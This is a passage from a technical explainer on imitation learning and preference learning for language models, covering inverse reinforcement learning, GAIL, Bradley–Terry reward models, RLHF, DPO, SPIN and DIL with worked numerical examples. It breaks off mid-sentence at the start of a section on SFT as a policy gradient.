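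| β | Chance of writing the best, second and third answer | Chance of preferring the best to the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | 95% |

Fitting a reward function reverses this calculation by inferring rewards from choices. If the choices are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, so we can fit one reward function to demonstrations and comparisons together.

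The two kinds of data are useful at different times. If one of 1,000 possible answers is much better than the rest, a single demonstration will probably identify it, while a comparison between two random answers leaves it out 998 times in 1,000. If the best answer in the table is already known, but not which of the other two has a reward of 1 and which has 0, another demonstration of the best answer doesn't help distinguish them, because its probability is 0.67 either way. One comparison between those two shifts the odds on which is better from even to 73 to 27. Jeon and colleagues let a system choose which kind of feedback to request, and in the environments they tested, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons later.

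A comparison records both options, but a demonstration records only what the writer wrote, so the other options the writer considered must be guessed. If the writer never thought of the best answer and wrote the second-best, the formula treats the best one as rejected.

### Why infer a reward at all

Behavior cloning learns a policy from demonstrations without a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to extract the reward function behind observed, optimal behavior. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their reason, that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a policy copied from driving on dry roads has learned steering angles that are wrong on ice. A reward for staying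 in the lane and arriving on time still applies on ice, and a planner that knows how the car handles there can use it to work out new angles.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards explain the same behavior. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next-best one and, among those, rewards that are zero in most states.

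More data does not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect knowledge of the optimal behavior leaves the reward undetermined. Suppose a car earns 1 extra point for entering a tunnel and loses 1 for leaving it. Every drive through the tunnel has the same total as before, so we cannot tell from complete drives whether the bonus exists. The bonus would matter in a new town where the destination is inside a tunnel, because the car would keep the point. Cao and colleagues characterize all the rewards that lead to a given policy when the expert's choices are partly random, and show that watching the expert in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

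A learner doesn't need the true reward if the aim is only to perform as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their learner comes close to the expert's performance under the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of highway and the number of left turns, then a learner whose average features equal the expert's has the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

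### The maximum-entropy model

Many policies have the same average features, so matching them does not settle which policy to use. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. When each action has a fixed result, that distribution is

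$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\tau$ holds the feature totals of trajectory τ, θ holds the weights, and *Z* is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for demonstrations with β = 1 and a linear reward. The weights come from maximum likelihood, and the gradient of the average log-likelihood is the expert's average features minus the model's:

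$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,f_\tau$$

If the expert averages two left turns per trip and the current model averages five, the gradient for left turns is −3, so the next update lowers the reward for left turns. The updates stop when the averages match, and by Abbeel and Ng's argument, the model must then perform as well as the expert.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described a route by its road types and turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and destination. Its most likely route matched 78.8 percent of the distance the drivers took, compared with 72.4 percent for the fastest route and 77.7 percent for the best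 rival method that also learned a reward. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning a reward, and only about one point came from the maximum-entropy model.

One rival method applied the exponential formula separately at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. That method splits its probability evenly at the first fork, giving the separate route 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The maximum-entropy model compares whole routes and gives each a third. The second result seems right, because the way the map branches should not count as a driver's preference.

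If a language model's reward can be any function of the prompt and the answer, the exponential formula can produce any distribution over answers. The distribution that best fits the demonstrations is then the one SFT would find, and the reward is the logarithm of its probabilities. Learning a reward first can therefore change the result only if the reward function is more restricted than the policy or is also fitted to other data, such as comparisons.

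### A game between a policy and a critic

The sum *Z* is practical to compute on a road map, where routes share segments and an algorithm can work backwards from the destination, but not over all possible 200-token answers. One alternative is to estimate the learner's part of the gradient from samples and train a second model to detect how those samples differ from the demonstrations.

*RAIL* (2017) writes inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning as one game:

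$$\min_{\pi}\max_{c}\;\Big\{J_c(\pi)-J_c(\text{expert})-H(\pi)\Big\}$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected total cost when *c* sets the cost of each step. A critic picks a *c* that is high for the learner's actions and low for the expert's. The learner changes its policy π to lower this cost, with a bonus *H* for keeping its actions varied. If no cost in the critic's class distinguishes the learner from the expert, the learner performs as well as the expert on every cost in that class, including the true cost if the class contains it.

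In Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, the critic is a neural network that classifies actions as the learner's or the expert's. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the training loop:

1. The learner acts for some episodes.
2. The critic trains to output a number *D* near 1 for the learner's state-action pairs and near 0 for the expert's.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy with log *D* as the cost, along with a bonus for entropy.
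4. The loop repeats with new episodes.

For a perfect critic, *D* is the learner's share of all visits to a pair. The cost is −0.29 for a pair the learner visits three times as often as the expert (*D* = 0.75) and −1.39 for one the expert visits three times as often as the learner (*D* = 0.25). The learner therefore shifts toward actions it takes less often than the expert. When the two behave alike, *D* is 0.5 everywhere and the cost no longer favors any action.

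GAIL needs no new labels from the expert, but it needs many episodes because each new critic creates another reinforcement learning problem for the learner. In *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) starts the learner's practice from states in the demonstrations, so the learner doesn't have to find them by trial and error. This can reduce exploration by an amount exponential in the horizon. TextGAIL, Zeng and colleagues' version for text, trains the critic on complete answers. Practice episodes are easier to generate for text because the only environment is the text generated so far.

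### Who needs an environment, and who needs an expert

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe most imitation methods as the same kind of game between a learner and a critic. A *moment* is the average value of a function of states and actions, and a learner that matches the expert on every relevant moment must perform as well as the expert. The methods differ in which moments the critic can compare.

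| What the critic compares | Needs an environment to practice in | Needs an expert on call | Extra cost at worst | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's episodes with the expert's | Yes | No | Order of ε*T* | GAIL |
| Their actions in the expert's states | No | No | Order of ε*T*² | Behavior cloning |
| Their actions in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | Order of ε*HT* | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

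Here ε is the largest average difference per step that a critic can still detect after training, with the critic's functions scaled to stay small. *H*, like *u* in the analysis of DAgger, is the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the expert then takes over. The third row is therefore no better than the second when mistakes cannot be undone.

A cliff road shows where the extra factor of *T* comes from. Suppose that in an episode of *T* = 1,000 steps, the learner drives off the cliff at the first step with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. On average, it spends 100 steps per episode at the bottom of the cliff. A critic limited to the expert's states measures a 10 percent disagreement in one state out of 1,000, which averages to 0.0001. A critic that uses the learner's own states measures an error of 0.1, because the learner is at the bottom of the cliff in 10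 percent of all steps. This error is 1,000 times larger than the first, although the learner's behavior is the same.

Matching whole episodes is therefore a harder training problem, as Swamy and colleagues point out, and the better bound depends on solving it. The quadratic row also does not mean that cloning usually fails this way. Every demonstration on the cliff road includes the first state, so even a modest number should correct this error, which agrees with Foster and colleagues' analysis of log loss. On simulated robot tasks in Swamy's thesis, cloning solved every task with 25 demonstrations, but other methods outperformed it when there were fewer.

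### From comparisons to a reward model

Bradley and Terry published the formula for comparisons in 1952. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a *random utility* model, in which a person sees each answer's reward plus some random error and picks the answer with the higher total. The errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that such an error is below *z* is $\exp(-e^{-z})$.

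Let answer 1, with its error, appear to be worth *u*. It wins if answer 2 appears to be worth less. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over all values of *u*, gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-(u-r_1)}\,e^{-e^{-(u-r_1)}}\,e^{-e^{-(u-r_2)}}\,du$$

The substitution $v=e^{-u}$ turns this into an easy integral:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_1}e^{-v(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}\,dv=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

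Here σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each additional answer adds a factor to the first integral and a term to the denominator of the result. Including all possible answers gives the formula for demonstrations, so the same random errors produce both models.

The reward model for a chatbot is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. It turns the prompt and the answer into a list of features φ, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA 7B, and the new layer multiplies them by weights η. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, training solves

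$$\hat\eta=\arg\max_\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sigma\!\left(\eta^\top\big[\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)$$

Liu and colleagues observe that this is logistic regression on feature differences. In practice, training also adjusts the network that produces the features.

The gradient for one comparison has the same form as Ziebart and colleagues' gradient for demonstrations. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, the gradient is

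$$\phi(x,y_w)-\big[p\,\phi(x,y_w)+(1-p)\,\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

For a reward that is linear in features, the gradient of a comparison's log-likelihood is the features of the chosen answer minus the average features under the model. This average is easy to compute because it covers only the two answers being compared, whereas learning from demonstrations requires an average over all possible answers. This is a large practical advantage of comparisons for fitting a reward.

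In the comparison about the president of South Africa, the preferred answer gave the correct name, included a caveat and was longer. If each of these is a feature, one update raises the weight on all three, because this comparison gives no way to tell which one mattered. That requires other comparisons, such as one in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. If most preferred answers in the data are long, the reward model will learn to favor length.

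Comparisons leave three properties of the reward undetermined:

- Adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt changes no difference within that prompt, so the reward is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better. Fixing the score of one reference answer per prompt removes this freedom.
- A large difference in reward can mean that people care a lot or only that they judge consistently. Tripling every reward has the same effect on the predicted choices as tripling β.
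- If one answer wins every recorded comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward goes to infinity. Some limit on the weights, or an early stop to training, has to keep it finite.

### Reducing preferences to ordinary rewards

A comparison contains less information than a numerical reward, so reinforcement learning from comparisons might seem harder than the ordinary kind. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that for a wide range of problems it isn't much harder. Their result is another reduction. It runs an existing reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and supplies the rewards it asks for:

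1. Pick one trajectory as a fixed baseline, and start with all the reward functions under consideration.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, check whether the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how much better it is than the baseline.
3. If they do, return that value. Nobody has to compare anything.
4. If they don't, have people compare the trajectory with the baseline many times. Convert the share of wins *p* into a reward difference, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and discard the reward functions that do not fit.

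If a trajectory beats the baseline in 73 of 100 comparisons, its estimated reward is 1.0 higher than the baseline's, give or take about 0.2. These rewards are approximate, so the algorithm has to tolerate small errors. Measuring every reward against the same baseline shifts them all by the same constant, which does not change which policy is best.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the complexity of the class of reward functions and the accuracy required. It does not grow with the number of episodes, because after enough comparisons the reward functions not yet ruled out agree nearly everywhere. Learning from preferences is therefore no obstacle in principle, although the learner may still need many episodes.

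The conditions are fairly strict, since the true reward has to be in the class and the formula that links rewards to choices has to be known. Large differences in reward are also hard to measure. An answer that is better by 6 points wins 99.75 percent of the time, so 100 comparisons will usually contain no losses, which makes the estimated difference infinite. The number of comparisons the theory requires therefore rises with the size of the difference. In practice, labelers rarely judge the same pair a hundred times, and if they did, their errors would probably not be independent.

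### Surpassing the demonstrator

A policy that perfectly imitates an expert performs exactly as well as that expert. Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations tends to have the same limit, because it looks for a reward under which the expert seems nearly optimal. Comparisons can show what counts as better even when all the attempts are poor. If an evaluator prefers a slow lap to a very slow one, and a moderate lap to the slow one, a reward that increases with speed explains both choices. Training a policy on that reward favors driving faster than anyone in the data.

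Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, used 12 recordings for each of eight Atari games, made by a game-playing program at successive stages of its training. The researchers ranked the recordings from worst to best and used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give higher total rewards to clips from better recordings. They then trained a new player by reinforcement learning, using only the network's rewards.

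The new player beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, all except the mine-exploration game Hero. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, while the best recording scored 32. The method also tolerated some errors in the rankings. But the recordings came from a program that was still improving, so they covered a range of skill from which the reward could extrapolate. The method could have learned little from twelve equally good recordings.

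Ranking attempts requires someone who can tell good ones from bad. A follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), removes this requirement. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing from 2 percent to all of its actions with random ones. More noise should make the clone play worse, so D-REX ranks the attempts by noise level and then learns a reward from the ranking, as T-REX does.

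With ten demonstrations per game, D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games. In Beam Rider, the best demonstration scored 2,216 and D-REX averaged about 7,200. In Pong, D-REX did worse than both the average demonstration and the plain clone. D-REX used no human preferences. Beyond the demonstrations, it relied only on practice and the assumption that random actions make play worse. That assumption would fail for a demonstrator who plays no better than chance.

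Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agent first learned from demonstrations, then practiced with a reward model in place of the game's score. The reward model was trained on comparisons between short clips of play. In most experiments, a program supplied up to 6,800 comparisons per run by choosing the clip with the higher true score. The agents beat an imitation-only baseline in seven of nine games and exceeded human performance in two.

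Demonstrations helped most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs a long series of correct moves to score at all. With comparisons alone, the agent rarely produced a clip worth preferring. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues later found that demonstrations are most useful at the beginning and comparisons are better for refinement. The program's consistent judgments probably inflated the method's results, since runs with human labelers generally did worse.

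All these results depend on the learned reward remaining correct for behavior better than any in the data. The comparisons don't guarantee this, and a policy that optimizes the reward hard enough can exploit its errors.

### When no reward fits

A reward puts all answers on one scale. According to Zeng and colleagues, this presupposes that a person can compare any two answers, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Bradley–Terry assumes more. If A beats B in 73 percent of comparisons and B beats C in 73 percent, A has to beat C in 88 percent. If A instead beat C in 75 or 99 percent, no set of rewards would fit exactly, although the order of the answers would still be clear.

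Pooling several people's choices can remove even the order. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can agree with every majority, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and so predicts a 50% chance of either outcome in every comparison, although the raters actually split two to one. Collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model does not help. Swamy's thesis raises this objection to reward models in general, since datasets large enough for language models have to combine raters who disagree.

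The proposed reply drops the reward and treats the comparisons as a game. Two policies each write an answer, and a rater picks the winner. The *minimax winner*, an idea from the theory of voting, is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(y\succ y'),\qquad y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'$$

If ties count as half a win, such a policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, because the game is the same for both sides. In the example, it writes each answer a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always wrote C.

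Earlier ways of finding the minimax winner trained two models against each other, which is expensive and hard to scale. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, self-play preference optimization, needs only one. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the policy currently writes A most of the time, then C wins most often and becomes more common, and B gains in turn. The policy can keep circling, but no-regret learning, the theory behind DAgger, guarantees that its average over training approaches the minimax winner. (SPIN, a method with a similar name, also has a model compete with its own output, but it learns from demonstrations.)

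Wang, Liu and Jin reach the same solution, which they call the von Neumann winner, and reduce finding it to multi-agent reinforcement learning. This is harder than single-agent reinforcement learning, so circular preferences make learning more difficult.

The game-theoretic approach gives a policy that no other policy beats on average, but whichever answer a user receives, two of the three raters would have preferred the same alternative. Each rater in the example is consistent, so three separate reward models could fit the data, although a single model cannot. Using separate models requires knowing who made each comparison and deciding whose reward should apply to each user.

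## When fitting preferences is a form of imitation

RLHF trains a policy to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here β is the price of moving away from the reference. (In the formulas for people's choices, the same letter stood for reliability.) The penalty is a safeguard against errors in the reward model, and it also gives the problem an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in four steps:

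1. Write both terms as one average over the policy's answers and divide by −β. The task is now to minimize the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$.
2. Move the reward inside the logarithm, which gives $\ln\big(\pi/(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$.
3. The new denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers. Divide it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and call the resulting distribution π*.
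4. The original objective now equals $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise.

The optimum is therefore the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy generates them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

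| Reward | Reference | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With β = 1, the optimal policy scores 1.14 on the objective. The reference policy scores 0.90, and a policy that always writes the best answer scores only 0.39 because the penalty cancels most of its reward.

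Step 4 shows that RLHF is imitation in the sense that maximizing its objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to π*. On-policy distillation minimizes the same quantity with a teacher model in place of π*. But in RLHF, no person or model demonstrated π* by writing the three answers in the proportions 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and calculating *Z* over all possible answers would take too much compute.

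Reinforcement learning can still aim at this target, because the ratio of two answers' probabilities under π* does not involve *Z*. But it lacks the teacher's token-by-token feedback. The probability π* gives to the next token depends on the rewards of every possible completion of the answer, so RLHF usually scores whole answers.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

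$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model says that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term with *Z* is the same for both and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing π* with the policy in training and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

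$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the example with β = 1, the log-ratio is ln(0.47/0.2) = 0.86 for the best answer and ln(0.43/0.5) = −0.14 for the second. Their difference is 1, the true difference in reward.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and changing that constant does not change the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of rewards differing only by such constants contains exactly one that is β times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability.

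DPO's training procedure resembles behavior cloning. It is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, and the policy never generates text during training. Each update raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ranking is. Without this weight, the model could degenerate. The weight is 0.88 when the log-ratio, multiplied by β, is 2 higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, and 0.12 when it is 2 lower.

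The first experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, higher even than PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual RLHF algorithm) trained on the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not improve much on the model it started from.

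### Imitating the preferred answers

That last result looks awkward for a claim in Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of preferred answers. Their argument starts from a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$ and fits *r* by maximum likelihood on the preferred answers, as SFT would. The loss for one prompt is

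$$-r(x,y_w)+\ln\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every possible answer, so they replace the reference policy in it with a distribution that gives each of the two compared answers probability one half. Up to a constant, the loss is then $-\ln\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, the usual reward model loss. Reinforcement learning then distills the fitted policy into a model that can generate text. On this account, RLHF imitates the preferred answers in two steps, first by minimizing forward KL and then by minimizing reverse KL.

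The replacement does change the result, though. Suppose both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy in the example, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. The best, second-best and third-best answers then appear among the preferred answers in the proportions 0.29, 0.52 and 0.18. Exact imitation of the preferred answers would keep these proportions, but RLHF with the true rewards and β = 1 gives 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. An answer only has to be better than one other answer to be preferred, and the second-best answer is often preferred because the reference policy generates it often. This probably also explains part of the weak result for SFT on preferred summaries.

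The claim is exact for another kind of data, in which each preferred answer is a sample from an expert *p* and each rejected answer is an independent sample from the reference *q*. Given one answer from each source in unknown order, the probability that *a* is the expert's and *b* the reference's is

$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b)+p(b)\,q(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\ln\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

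This is the Bradley–Terry formula with ln(*p*/*q*) as the reward. Reweighting *q* by the exponential of that reward gives *p*, so with β = 1 the optimum of DPO is the expert's distribution. Xiao and colleagues use essentially this fact to derive DPO as a special case of their method, direct imitation learning (DIL).

DIL drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and aims directly at the distribution of preferred answers. If ρ(*y*) is the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference's, the default loss is

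$$-\rho(y_w)+\tfrac12\,\rho(y_l)^2$$

If rejected answers were samples from the reference, this loss would be lowest, on average, when the policy matched the preferred answers exactly. Actual rejected answers only approximate such samples, because people picked them as the worse ones. In the example, the worst answer makes up 30 percent of the reference's output but 41.5 percent of the rejected answers.

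Xiao and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and tested them on tasks including school mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.1 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 38.7 |
| DIL | 32.2 | 49.0 |

DPO made both models worse at mathematics and DIL made them better, although with Mistral three other preference methods beat DIL on this test. When a smaller model was trained on human comparisons, GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the SFT model's 75 percent of the time, and DPO's 71 percent of the time.

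The difference in mathematics probably arises because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. A method that imitates the preferred answers should keep them probable. Xiao and colleagues found that the preferred answers became less probable under DPO, and that the drop was smallest under DIL.

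### Demonstrations as winning answers

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) collects exactly the kind of data for which comparisons amount to imitation. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use only demonstrations and treat each one as the winner of a comparison:

1. The current model writes its own answer to every prompt in the demonstration set.
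2. A copy of the model trains with the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred answer, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the current model as the reference.
3. The trained copy becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

This is the game from GAIL with one network in both roles, since the log-ratio serves as the critic. If each round reaches its optimum, the new model is proportional to

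$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where λ plays the role of β. Suppose demonstrations open with "Hello" half the time and the model does so 90 percent of the time. With λ = 2, one round brings the model to 75 percent and the next to 63. With λ = 1, a single round reaches 50. The process stops only when the model matches the demonstrations, so SPIN has the same target as SFT and the same ceiling.

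In one example, a prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The SFT model invented exact percentages for cars, buses, bikes and walking. After one round of SPIN, it said it had no current figures and described the options in general terms, as the demonstration did. Over four rounds of SPIN, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, although the model had already trained on the same dataset. More passes of SFT added less than one point. By the second round, SPIN scored higher than DPO trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

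Swamy and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a simplified SPIN does nothing that SFT doesn't. Their version has a linear loss in place of the logistic one and draws each rejected answer from the policy as it currently stands. Every update then pushes the demonstration up and the model's own sample down. The second push averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to 1:

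$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The expected update is therefore identical to SFT's, for any class of policies.

SPIN itself differs in both respects, since it keeps the rejected answers fixed for a whole round and uses a logistic loss. With fixed answers, a linear loss has no minimum, because the model can always lower it by making those answers less probable. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss for this reason. At the start of a round, when the model and its opponent are the same, the logistic loss weights all pairs equally and the expected update still points in SFT's direction. After that, the two methods' updates differ, though both have the same target.

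### When RLHF and direct fitting agree

Swamy and colleagues also compare RLHF with direct fitting. Any policy defines a reward for an answer, the sum of its log probabilities over the tokens. Their first theorem assumes the following:

- Both methods fit the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
- The class of reward models contains exactly the rewards that policies in the policy class define.
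- Every optimization reaches its exact optimum.
- Each optimum is unique. (If not, the result holds for the sets of optima.)
- There is no reference policy. An entropy bonus with weight 1 replaces the KL penalty.

Under these conditions, RLHF and direct fitting return the same policy. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy maximize the same objective over the same functions, so the best reward is the sum of the best policy's log probabilities. Reinforcement learning then maximizes this reward plus the entropy bonus. The optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of the reward, so it is the directly fitted policy.

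A second theorem restores the reference policy, with β = 1, and shows that RLHF and DPO agree. It also requires the policy class to contain the best of all possible policies, both for DPO and for direct fitting without a reference. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

### The reward inside an SFT model

The connection also runs the other way, from demonstrations to rewards. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that SFT is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, a method of inverse reinforcement learning from 2021. That method learns one function *Q* of states and actions, which defines both a policy and a reward:

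$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$$

Here *s'* is the state after *a*. Training maximizes the demonstrations' total reward minus *V* at the prompt. Combining the last two definitions gives

$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$$

Over a whole answer, all the *V* terms cancel except the first, since *V* is zero at the end. Subtracting *V* at the prompt removes the first term too, so the objective becomes the sum of the log probabilities, which SFT maximizes. This result holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the reward has no extra penalty.

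With an entropy bonus, the policy that maximizes this reward is the SFT model itself. Without the bonus, the reward favors short answers, because every additional token has a negative log probability. The researchers therefore subtract a baseline and score each token by

$$\hat r(s,a)=\ln\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{half}}$ is a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT.

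Reinforcement learning on this score extrapolates from the change that the second half of SFT made. If a KL penalty holds the policy near the SFT model, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}/\pi_{\mathrm{half}})^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the probability of one was 0.4 at the halfway point and 0.5 after SFT. With β = 1, reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6.

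The scores can also locate a mistake. Li and colleagues changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a solution to a problem about overtime pay, and the wrong digit received a low score while most other tokens' scores stayed the same. This is one hand-picked example, but the training results are broader. The researchers trained four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers better than the SFT models' answers 55 to 67 percent of the time across three tests, compared with 51 to 59 percent for SPIN. Without the halfway baseline, the trained models mostly lost to the SFT models. Giving the total score only at the end of the answer worked nearly as well on Gemma but lost to plain SFT on Mistral.

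*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model as the baseline instead, so the reward measures everything that SFT changed. This reward can also score answers to prompts that have no demonstrations. On Mistral 7B, SFT averaged 30.0 across four benchmarks, and PPO with this reward raised the average to 32.4, while longer SFT lowered it to 24.2. SPIN scored 28.3, slightly worse than SFT, so its advantage in other experiments doesn't carry over to every dataset. On Llama 3 8B, the method raised a score for following instructions from 28 to 41 percent, but the score on graduate-level science questions with written reasoning fell from 26 to 18 percent.

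### SFT as a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning raises the log probability of the policy's own samples in proportion to their reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the SFT update in the same form. For a demonstration *y\**,

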